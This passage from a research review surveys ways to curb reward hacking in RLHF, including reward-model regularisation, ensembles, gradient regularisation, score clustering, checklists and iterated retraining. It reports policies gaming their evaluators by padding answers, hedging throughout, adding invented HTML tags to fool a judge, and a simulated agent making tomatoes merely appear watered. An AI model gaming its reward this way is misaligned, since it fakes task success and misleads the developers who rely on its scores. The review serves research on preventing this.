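| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

At the strongest setting, the combined drop in accuracy on easy and normal pairs almost exactly cancels the gain on hard ones. Without the penalty, the reward model did slightly worse than guessing on hard pairs. This would be expected if it relied on a superficial cue that usually picks the right answer in easy pairs and the wrong one in hard pairs. Reducing that reliance would raise accuracy on hard pairs and lower it on the others. This could make the reward model better for training a policy, since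 a policy can learn to exploit a superficial cue.

A more direct way to reduce oversensitivity is to train the reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that this made reward models more consistent when researchers altered the inputs, including in ways largely unrelated to paraphrasing. Safety questions were the exception, possibly because the training data contained no explicit examples of them. A language-model judge also preferred the outputs that the regularised reward model helped produce.

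A policy trained on a reward model that ignores paraphrasing could freely vary its wording, much as Karras and colleagues' generator began producing shifted faces. Changes in wording are usually harmless but might not be in a contract or a dosage instruction.

### Averaging several evaluators

If three reward models make independent errors of the same typical size, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error to a third. But reward models trained on the same labels tend to make similar errors. If each of M models has an error variance of v, and the correlation between any two models' errors is c, then

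variance of the average error = v × (c + (1 − c)/M)

| Reward models | Variance if c = 0 | Variance if c = 0.5 | Variance if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 3 | 0.33v | 0.67v | 0.87v |
| 10 | 0.10v | 0.55v | 0.82v |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50v | 0.80v |

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging more models can remove at most a fifth of the error variance. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every model shares. Suppose three reward models overrate a long answer by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9 points because their annotators liked length. Their average overrates it by 1 point. The more cautious rule of taking the lowest score still overrates it by 0.9.

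Taking the lowest score helps when at least one model doesn't share the mistake. If the third model had underrated the answer by 0.3 points, the average would still be 0.6 too high, but the lowest score would no longer reward the policy for length. Some developers instead lower the score wherever the models' scores differ, but this also fails when all the models share an error, because the error doesn't make their scores differ. Changing only the order of the training data may not make the scores differ much. The ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained this way gave similar score gaps for most pairs.

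Using three reward models together, known as an ensemble, improved accuracy consistently in the GRM experiments, while smoothing and margins did not. With 400,000 pairs, the ensemble beat the standard GRM on MT-Bench, another unfamiliar test, by 73.7 to 73.4 per cent, but with 40,000 pairs it was well behind. It also takes three times as much computation to train and run. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had concluded that ensembles help mitigate overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more guarded, stating in the title of *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

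*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed for scoring by averaging the weights of several reward models into a single network. If scores were a linear function of the weights, this would give the same result as averaging the scores. In a deep network it only approximates that result, and it works best when the models started from the same pretrained weights and haven't moved far apart. That similarity also makes shared errors more likely. Since the merged model gives only one score, developers can no longer take the lowest score or check for disagreement.

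These results on averaging all predate 2025. Hong et al. and Pan et al. compared their newer methods with many alternatives, but not with an ensemble of reward models, so we can't tell from their experiments whether averaging would still be competitive.

### Did the trained policies improve?

The policies often improved more than the reward models' accuracy did. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to compare policies trained with their soft labels to policies trained with ordinary labels, on 100 examples per task.

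| Task | Soft labels won | Tied | Soft labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to harmful requests | 69 | 24 | 7 |
| Being helpful | 24 | 60 | 16 |
| Summaries, familiar source | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| Summaries, new source | 61 | 5 | 34 |

The soft-label policy's advantage was large on three of the tasks, although the ordinary reward model had reached higher peak accuracy on the original validation labels. On helpfulness, the difference between its 24 wins and 16 losses could easily be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the soft-label policy won 55.3 per cent of comparisons, but its answers were 14 per cent longer, and language-model judges may favour longer answers.

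In the GRM experiments, a reward model trained on the whole dataset measured the true quality of outputs, while the evaluators being tested learned from only 20,000 pairs. With 7-billion-parameter evaluators and up to 405 drafts per prompt, choosing the draft the evaluator scored highest raised true quality by 1.5 points with GRM and 0.5 with an ordinary reward model. Ensembles also helped, but less than GRM. When the researchers instead trained a policy with Proximal Policy Optimization, the true quality of its outputs soon began to fall with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with GRM. GRM still worked well after they reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. However, random reversals are an easier test than consistent bias because they don't lead every reward model to learn the same wrong rule.

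The sharpest contrast came from the sum-to-zero penalty, which left overall accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged. Hong and colleagues nevertheless report that a policy trained with the penalised 8-billion-parameter reward model wrote answers 40 per cent shorter and had a 7 per cent higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. In a smaller experiment, ArmoRM's score for the policy stopped improving halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but rose steadily with the penalised one. ArmoRM itself often gives different scores to equally good answers, so part of that rise could reflect its scoring biases.

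CleanRM raised the safety scores of a policy based on Qwen3-8B. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, the score rose from 0.665 with an uncorrected reward model to 0.794. On FFT, a second safety test, it rose from 0.287 to 0.515. Pan and colleagues didn't report whether the policy remained helpful, and a policy can become safer by refusing more requests.

Benchmark accuracy probably understates the value of regularisation, because it doesn't measure the size of score gaps and because a policy in training produces kinds of answer that the benchmark doesn't contain. Regularisation can help the policy by reducing extreme scores on those answers, without changing how the evaluator ranks any benchmark pair.

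### Constraining the policy instead

Developers can also leave the evaluator as it is and limit how the policy uses it. A KL divergence penalty does this, but it stops the policy from reaching good answers far from its starting point.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) let the policy move further from its starting point but discourage it from settling on sharp peaks in the score, where a small change to the policy lowers the score a lot. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a sudden jump in the score is probably an error in the evaluator.

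They turn this into a lower limit on the evaluator's extra loss compared with perfect scores. Suppose that two similar answers never truly differ by more than 0.5 points, but that 10 per cent of all the pairs the policy writes are similar answers that the evaluator scores more than 2 points apart. The extra loss is then at least

2 × (sigmoid(2) − sigmoid(0.5))² × 0.1 = 0.013

Large gaps between an evaluator's scores for similar answers are oversensitive judgements. Training can reduce their effect by moving the policy towards answers where these gaps are rarer.

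The method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the policy's gradient, which is large where the score changes steeply. The program calculates the gradient, moves the weights a small distance along it, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference to estimate how to reduce the penalty. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent writing the answers.

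The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In some runs a rule checked the final answer, and in others a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which was given the correct answer, graded the solution. The table shows the trained models' true accuracy.

| Constraint on the policy | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
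|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Training against the judge without any constraint nearly destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. Unconstrained policies learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, but with the rule it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points, which shows that constraining a policy can hurt performance when the evaluator is reliable. Gradient regularisation did best in every column. It also helped with the rule, where there was no learned evaluator to overfit, so some of its benefit must come from more stable training.

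The largest policy tested won 59.2 per cent of comparisons on general instructions when trained with gradient regularisation, 52.8 per cent with the KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged these comparisons, so the results can't reveal mistakes in its preferences. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with reward models of different accuracy, gradient regularisation had the clearest advantage with the weaker ones. With the strongest, a KL penalty worked slightly better than gradient regularisation when they periodically reset its reference to the current policy.

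None of this changes the evaluator, so the same reward model will make the same mistakes if developers later use it to choose among sixteen drafts. Choosing among drafts involves no gradient to regularise. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour flat peaks where the score is wrong, although they didn't observe this. A reward model that gives slightly more credit for each extra sentence, on every topic, has no sharp peak to penalise.

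## Do coarser scores and simpler rules judge better?

Constraining a policy leaves the evaluator's false distinctions in place. Developers can instead remove distinctions from the evaluator by having it consider fewer features of an answer or by grouping similar scores together. Both methods discard information. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that this can make predictions more accurate, and there is now some evidence that it also helps reward models.

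### Why ignoring information can help

Suppose an answer's quality depends on its accuracy and clarity, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A developer could estimate these weights from marked answers, or could give both features a weight of 0.5. Equal weights are slightly wrong, but noise in the marks can't change them. The table shows how much squared error each approach adds to a prediction. It assumes uncorrelated features, and a variance of 1 for each feature and for the noise in the marks.

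| Marked answers | Estimated weights | Equal weights, if the true ones are 0.6 and 0.4 | Equal weights, if the true ones are 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Estimating the weights from n marked answers adds variance of about 1/n per weight. Using equal weights instead adds a bias that doesn't shrink as the developer marks more answers. When the true weights are close to equal, equal weights predict better until the developer has about 100 marked answers, but when one feature matters far more than the other, they do worse in every row.

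In a 1979 paper and earlier work, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that equal weights could predict almost as well as multiple regression, the standard method of estimating weights, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, report that eminent people in Dawes's audiences told him the results were impossible. The early comparisons were slightly uneven because researchers tested only regression on new data.

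A rule called take-the-best ignores even more, because it bases each choice on a single cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, used computer simulations to compare it with procedures that combine all the available information. The task was to decide which of two cities has more people, using yes-or-no cues such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Each cue has a validity:

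validity = correct inferences using the cue / possible inferences using the cue

Suppose that in 100 pairs of cities, only one of the two has a top team, and that city is the larger one in 87 pairs. The validity of the football cue is then 0.87. To compare two new cities, take-the-best follows three steps:

1. Search through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the cities differ.
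3. Choose the city that this cue favours.

If the best cue is whether a city is the national capital, and neither city is, the rule uses the next cue, which is whether a city has a top football team. If only one city has such a team, the rule picks that city, even if the other has a university, an airport and a trade fair.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared take-the-best, equal weights and regression on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Ten of the data sets came from a textbook on regression, so the choice of data didn't obviously favour simple rules. On average, regression fitted the known data best but predicted new cases worst. Take-the-best predicted new cases most accurately, although it looked up only 2.4 cues per decision on average, against 7.7 for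 the other two methods. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Simple rules can also use coarse inputs. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a decision tree for heart attack patients that asks at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rate. It treats a patient of 63 the same as one of 90, yet it classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods did. But simple rules can work well with precise inputs too. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) report simulations across 19 environments in which take-the-best did very well with cues that kept their full numerical values, even when training sets were tiny.

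### When simple rules lose

A rule can be too simple. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London, and a fourth-degree curve best predicted the temperatures on the other days. Simpler curves missed the seasonal pattern, while more complicated ones fitted chance variation.

Ignoring how cues overlap can also make take-the-best less accurate than a rule that accounts for it. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that recalculates each cue's validity after allowing for the cues already used. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, the recalculating version predicted better. In another, where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible, take-the-best predicted better. Nearly all of the difference in both cases came from variance, so the better rule changed less from sample to sample.

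The effect of more data is less clear. Critics tested take-the-best on the city problem against a neural network and other flexible methods. It matched or beat them when up to 40 per cent of the cities were available for training, but fell behind with more. According to a later reanalysis, the critics had included the training cities in their test, which favours methods that overfit. On held-out cities alone, take-the-best outperformed the other methods at every sample size.

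Early research suggested that weighting cues equally works well when outcomes are hard to predict, there are no more than about ten cases per cue, and the cues are correlated. Preference data have some of these properties, since annotators often disagree and longer answers tend to be more detailed. But a reward model starts with useful features from its original training as a language model, so it isn't estimating thousands of weights from scratch.

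A larger difference is that a policy in training changes its answers to raise its score, whereas a city doesn't change its features, such as whether it has a football club, to influence a forecaster's estimate of its size. If a rule depends on one cue, the policy needs to change only that cue to score higher. The studies therefore support using simple rules to judge a fixed set of answers more than they support using them as rewards.

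### Turning scores into groups

Reward clustering makes a reward model's scores coarser without ignoring any features of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues designed it for reward models that already exist, so it needs no retraining. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead trains a reward model on labels that record how strong each preference is.

The method scores each answer four times, using dropout to switch off a random 2 per cent of the reward model's network each time. If the four scores vary widely, the reward model's score for that answer is probably unreliable. The program then treats each score as normally distributed and calculates the probability that two answers' scores are really within Δ points of each other:

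P = Φ((Δ − g)/s) − Φ((−Δ − g)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here g is the gap between the two scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations under dropout, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The program merges similar answers into a cluster only if P is above a chosen limit for every pair in it. It then ranks the clusters by average score and gives all the answers in a cluster the same whole-number reward.

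The seven Wimbledon answers in the earlier table provide an example. For Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues used a Δ of 10 and a limit of 80 per cent. Suppose every score has a standard deviation of 2, which is an invented figure. The scores for Strýcová and Hsieh, the women's doubles champions, are 6.5 points apart, so P is 89 per cent and they can share a cluster. The scores for Djokovic and Farah are 18 points apart, so P is 0.2 per cent, which is too low for them to share one.

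The program sorts the answers into two clusters. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh get a reward of 2. Cabal and Farah, who won the men's doubles, get a reward of 1, the same as Sock and Hingis, who won nothing. Before clustering, Skywork's scores correctly ordered 9 of the 10 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, but tied none of the 11 pairs of equally good answers. After clustering, the rewards correctly order only 6 of the 10 but tie 5 of the 11.

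The same trade-off appeared in the researchers' tests on the Ties questions. The last column of the table shows how often every right answer to a question scored above every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All right answers above all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
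| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

For all four models, clustering raised specificity by more than it lowered discriminative ability, so the average of the two improved. On these figures, a weighted average would also improve for every model as long as discriminative ability counted for less than about 71 per cent of the total. A developer who mainly wants to keep wrong answers from tying with right ones would do better with the original scores. The last column falls so far because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the whole question.

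Coarse scores weren't enough by themselves. Dividing the answers to each question at the median score raised specificity to about 60 per cent, but discriminative ability fell to about 67 per cent and the average of the two got worse for every model. A median split puts half of the answers in each group even if only one answer is right. The boundaries between groups need to fall where quality changes.

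Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering them didn't help either. Three of the models performed about the same as before, and GRM performed worse. Taking more than four scores per answer didn't improve the clusters.

The researchers chose Δ and the limit for each reward model using only 13 handwritten prompts with labelled groups of equally good answers. The method therefore takes little work to set up, but a few examples determine which differences in score count. A Δ that suits short factual answers might be too large for essays, where small differences in score could reflect real differences in quality.

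### Does clustering produce better policies?

To test clustering in training, Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately biased reward models towards hedging. They collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sorted them by whether they followed the user's instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most preference pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, which made up 10 per cent of one dataset and 20 per cent of another, the answers were equally correct and the label favoured the hedged one.

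Policies trained on the resulting reward models first got better at following instructions, then worse. With 20 per cent hedging pairs, the policy began to hedge constantly. It solved a riddle with the answer "casino", but by step 112 it was inserting "possibly" throughout its explanation. With clustered scores, the policy reached a sensible answer by step 64 and kept it. Clustering allowed a little more hedging but preserved the policy's ability to follow instructions.

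A simpler remedy, limiting the most extreme scores, worked well when 10 per cent of the pairs were hedging pairs but failed badly at 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that when the bad habit influences the scores more, the limit may remove the reward for following instructions rather than the reward for the habit.

The labels favoured hedging, so these reward models hadn't overfitted. Clustering could help because hedging changed the score less than correctness did, so hedged and plain answers of the same quality could fall into one cluster. Clustering wouldn't remove an unwanted preference that changed the score as much as correctness did.

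The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four public reward models. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from collections of mathematics problems and precise instructions, and half from real chatbot conversations. They used GRPO with two strengths of KL penalty and three runs for each setting, then tested the trained models on IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH. Clustering raised the average by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as no clear difference. The next table shows the MATH scores, with standard deviations across runs. Before training, the model scored 47.2 on MATH.

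| Reward model | KL penalty | Original scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Low | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | Low | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | Low | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | Low | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | High | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | High | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | High | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
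| ArmoRM | High | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering the scores helped most where training on the original scores had damaged the model. With ArmoRM, clustering prevented most of the damage, but the policies still scored below the untrained model. Where training on the original scores had improved the model, clustering raised the average by at most 1.6 points and sometimes lowered it.

Clustering never made a policy significantly worse, but with Skywork V2 and the high penalty, the average fell by 18 points. This happened because one of the three runs collapsed and answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The drop would have been significant if the runs had varied less. Policies trained on the original scores sometimes collapsed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the collapse, but three runs are too few to tell.

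Skywork V2 was also the reward model whose specificity improved least on the Ties questions. We would expect this if specificity explains the benefit, but four reward models are too few to establish that.

Clustering slowed training from 64.3 prompts a minute to 55.8, which increased training time by about 15 per cent. GRPO should make fewer updates based on trivial differences, because a group of answers that all fall into one cluster produces no update. But clustering also removes real differences smaller than Δ, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow learning and lower the best level a policy reaches. Ranking the clusters also discards the distances between them, so an answer slightly better than the next cluster gets the same extra reward as one that is far better.

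All of these experiments used the same base model and the same training algorithm, GRPO, which magnifies small differences. Clustering might help less with an algorithm that doesn't.

### Length, word overlap and checklists

Some researchers have replaced the reward model with a simple formula. Verhoeven and colleagues write that rewarding a surface feature of answers often does little harm to the trained policy's performance. They cite *A Long Way to Go*, which covers rewards based on length alone, and Chang and colleagues (2025), who used BLEU.

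BLEU, an old measure of translation quality, counts how many of an answer's words and short phrases also appear in a reference answer, and penalises answers that are too short. Suppose the reference is "Take the tablet with food". The answer "Take the tablet without food" shares four of its five words with the reference, while "Have it with a meal" shares only one. BLEU therefore gives a higher score to the answer with the opposite meaning. It may still work as a reward if most answers that resemble a good reference are good. But much of the judgement behind a BLEU score comes from whoever wrote the references.

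Length has no such help, so its success is more surprising. One explanation is that reward models already rely so heavily on length that replacing them with it loses little. Another is that the final judges also favor long answers, so the policy appears to improve whether or not its answers become more useful. Either way, the result is stronger evidence that the reward models or judges are weak than that length is valuable.

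A policy can easily exploit a simple rule. Suppose the reward is 0.01 points per word, whether the words are useful detail or padding. Adding 50 words of padding then raises an answer's score by half a point. As the earlier example showed, a half-point gap can be enough to make the policy almost stop producing the unpadded answer.

With simple rules, developers can predict how a policy will exploit them. A developer who rewards length should expect padding and could stop adding points after 300 words. By contrast, OpenAI took several model releases to trace the goblins in its models' outputs to a reward.

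A checklist is a more promising simple rule. For a request to plan a meal, the items might be that the recipe avoids nuts, serves four, takes less than an hour, lists quantities and stays within the budget. If each item earns one point, the total is an equal-weight score like those Dawes studied. A rubric is similar but may use grades or different weights. Viswanathan and colleagues argued for checklists in their 2025 paper *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*.

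Equally good answers get the same score more often on a checklist than on a continuous scale. Suppose two answers both meet all five requirements on a checklist, and a judge wrongly fails each item 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The two answers will get the same total 64 per cent of the time.

A checklist is usually still a learned evaluator, because a language model decides whether an answer meets each item. A policy could satisfy "mentions the risks" by saying that there are risks, without explaining any. It could also learn which phrases the judge accepts as evidence that a recipe takes less than an hour. Breaking a judgement into five questions makes these tricks easier to find, but doesn't prevent them.

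### Why can random rewards work?

Verhoeven and colleagues also cite studies in which policies trained on noisy or even random rewards did about as well as those trained on a reward model. A random reward contains no information about which answers are good, so any improvement must come from the model's existing abilities, the training algorithm or the way researchers measured success. These results therefore don't show that evaluators are unimportant.

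Suppose a model has two ways of solving mathematics problems. One works 60 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If the model uses the better method on 70 per cent of problems, its accuracy is 48 per cent. Now suppose something in the training algorithm makes the model's most common method more common, whatever the rewards are. The model ends up always using the better method, and its accuracy rises to 60 per cent.

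Another model might use the better method on only 30 per cent of problems and have an accuracy of 32 per cent. The same training would make it always use the worse method, and its accuracy would fall to 20 per cent. An evaluator that could recognise right answers would have improved both models. If random rewards improve one base model, this therefore suggests that the model already favoured a good method, which the training strengthened. To show that the evaluator was unimportant, researchers would need to get similar results across many base models and find that an accurate evaluator did no better.

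Random rewards may also do less harm than a bad evaluator. Like the random noise that Wei and colleagues added to rewards, they give the policy no consistent false preference to learn. An evaluator's consistent mistakes could therefore harm a policy even if random rewards do not.

### What written criteria leave out

People often prefer one answer to another for reasons they find hard to state, and a checklist can't include a reason that nobody has written down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this matters. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from mathematics, software, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, and turned them into 42 prediction tasks. The judgements were real decisions, such as whether a journal article won a prize, a project accepted a piece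 of code or readers upvoted a story.

For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the decisions. One used only checks that a program could run, such as whether code passes its tests. Another added criteria written in words, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model applied to each text. The third was a full model that learned from the texts and decisions directly, with the results of the checks and criteria as extra input. The researchers then calculated how much of the full model's advantage over guessing the written criteria could match:

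articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

In predicting upvotes on short stories, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the articulated share, which is the criteria's gain over chance divided by the full model's, is 0.165/0.292, or 57 per cent.

| Decision | Articulated share |
|---|---|
| Stories in best-of lists | No measurable gap |
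| Upvotes for jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Upvotes for short stories | 57% |

The share was usually at least 85 per cent in mathematics, software, law and journalism, although some tasks in mathematics and software had gaps of more than a quarter. Programs alone did much worse, and on one task they captured only 13 per cent of what the full model could predict. Checks of mathematical correctness predicted which answer a questioner would accept barely better than guessing, presumably because most of the candidates were correct or people also wanted a clear explanation.

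Criteria worked best for the choices of expert editors and juries, and worst for the votes of large groups. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision. Spangher and colleagues link this to the idea that groups develop unwritten shared tastes.

The most obvious objection is that the researchers might have missed some criteria. They searched for criteria with several automated methods, then estimated how many remained from how often a new search found one. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. Using better judges to apply the criteria raised the AUC by at most 0.031 on any task.

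Overfitting is unlikely to explain the full model's lead, because the researchers tested all three methods on held-out texts. The model could still have won by learning patterns that have nothing to do with quality, such as when a story was posted. The researchers looked for such patterns and adjusted for them, which reduced the full model's AUC on story upvotes by about 0.05 but left it well ahead of the criteria. Some misleading patterns may remain, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that the rest of the gap is unstated knowledge.

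The missing preferences affected which texts the methods picked. In 13 of 16 tasks where people had chosen one item from a group, the full model identified their choice more often than the criteria did. Its advantage was 17 percentage points for highly cited papers, 7 for accepted mathematics answers and 6 for popular stories.

Spangher and colleagues then used both methods to rank answers written by language models. The full model's top-ranked answer placed at about the 70th percentile under the written criteria, but the criteria's top-ranked answer placed at only about the 60th percentile under the full model. For one story prompt, the criteria favoured a scene with plenty of dialogue, rising tension and a payoff, while the full model favoured a first-person account with a distinctive voice.

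These results seem to conflict with the success of take-the-best, because here the more complex method predicted new cases better. The full model had far more data than the studies of cities or schools, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it, since Spangher and colleagues found that the gap didn't depend on the size of the training set. Simple rules work best when the information they ignore adds more noise than signal, and the details of a story's style apparently contain a good deal of signal.

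The study didn't train a policy with any of the three methods. The full model can predict readers' choices, but it may not stay accurate once a policy is optimising its score, and its extra sensitivity to style could give the policy more to exploit. A policy trained on a checklist can instead neglect anything the checklist omits. Spangher and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that optimising a measure that leaves out part of the true goal can be worse than not optimising at all. They suggest measuring the gap for each kind of task, using written criteria where it is small, and considering human involvement where it is large.

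## Does supervision that is updated during training work better?

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the policy's answers, and a fixed checklist stops being useful once every answer meets every item. Developers can instead update the evaluator's training labels, its weights, or the written criteria it applies.

Updating an evaluator doesn't by itself prevent overfitting. Discriminators train for as long as the generator does, but they still memorised their training photographs until methods such as adaptive discriminator augmentation made this harder.

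### Choosing which labels to trust

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, train two reward models side by side on the same noisy preference pairs. For each batch of pairs, the method follows three steps:

1. Each reward model calculates how likely it thinks the labelled winner of each pair was to win.
2. It selects the pairs with the highest probabilities.
3. The other reward model trains on that selection and skips the rest.

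If developers expect 40 per cent of the labels to be wrong, each model selects 60 per cent of the pairs. The method relies on wrong labels being harder to fit than right ones, so a reward model tends to give them low probabilities. A model that filtered its own training data could confirm its own mistakes, and this version did worse in tests. Training starts with pairs that have large score gaps and moves on to pairs with smaller gaps, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

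The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for ordinary and collaborative training, after the researchers reversed some of the training labels at random.

| Training data | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% → 77.6% | 65.8% → 76.2% | 64.4% → 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% → 74.6% | 70.2% → 74.0% | 66.5% → 72.1% |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% → 86.2% | 69.4% → 78.8% | 60.6% → 69.4% |

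Zhang and colleagues highlight a gain of 9.94 points with HH-RLHF when 40 per cent of the labels were reversed, but the gain was larger, at 11.1 points, when none were. They think this is because the original dataset already contains many wrong labels. The method might also help for reasons unrelated to noise, such as the order of the pairs. With Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, the gain was 2.3 points on the original labels and 8.8 points when 40 per cent were reversed, which looks more like the effect of a noise filter. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains with 40 per cent of labels reversed were only 1.1 points for HH-RLHF and 1.5 for UltraFeedback.

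Policies trained with the collaborative reward model also did better when GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers. On helpfulness, the collaborative version won 44 per cent of comparisons and lost 14 per cent, while the policy trained with the ordinary reward model won 32 per cent and lost 25 per cent. On summaries, the collaborative version won 51 per cent and the ordinary one won 31 per cent. Another method, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of wrong labels, came close on helpfulness, with wins in 41 per cent of comparisons.

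This method can reinforce a bias that the models share, as can the soft labels that Wang and colleagues built from ten reward models. Random reversals don't test for a shared bias. The method also uses only the original dataset, so the evaluator can't learn from it about kinds of answer that the policy starts writing later.

### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

In iterated training, developers collect preferences on the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model on those preferences and train the policy again. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of this. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better one in place of a person. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

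In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from their original weights no longer collapsed, even when the new reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs. The first round had used the same number, so the improvement didn't depend on more data. Fresh pairs helped because they included the kinds of answer that the policy had learned to write.

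Combining the pairs from every round worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. It also took more training, because the reward models in the four rounds trained on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 per epoch in total instead of 4,000. The researchers didn't test a single round with 4,000 labels, so we can't tell how much of this extra benefit developers could get by collecting all the labels at the start.

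Averaging the old and new reward models was not clearly better than using the newest one. With somewhat larger reward models, averaging their scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as combining the data. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method.

Wolf and colleagues also tested whether a policy could recover from a bad evaluator. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from their original weights kept improving. A compromise started each round partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy. It improved scores on average, but the most overoptimised runs did not recover.

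The researchers attribute the failure to recover to the policy's outputs becoming less varied. A policy that nearly always produces the same kind of answer rarely produces a better one, so even a good evaluator has little to reward. This is some of the most direct evidence that training against a faulty evaluator can leave a language model less adaptable after developers replace the evaluator. The test was not fully controlled, because each policy generated the answers used to train its next reward model, so the policies that failed to recover also had different evaluators. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and larger ones may recover more easily.

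### Repairing part of a reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method that keeps a faulty hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. Training a new reward model would discard whatever the old reward got right.

One of their tests is a simple simulation of an agent that should water tomatoes. When the agent visits the sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear watered, so the agent can earn the reward without watering them. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's attempts and those of a reference policy, which waters some of the tomatoes.

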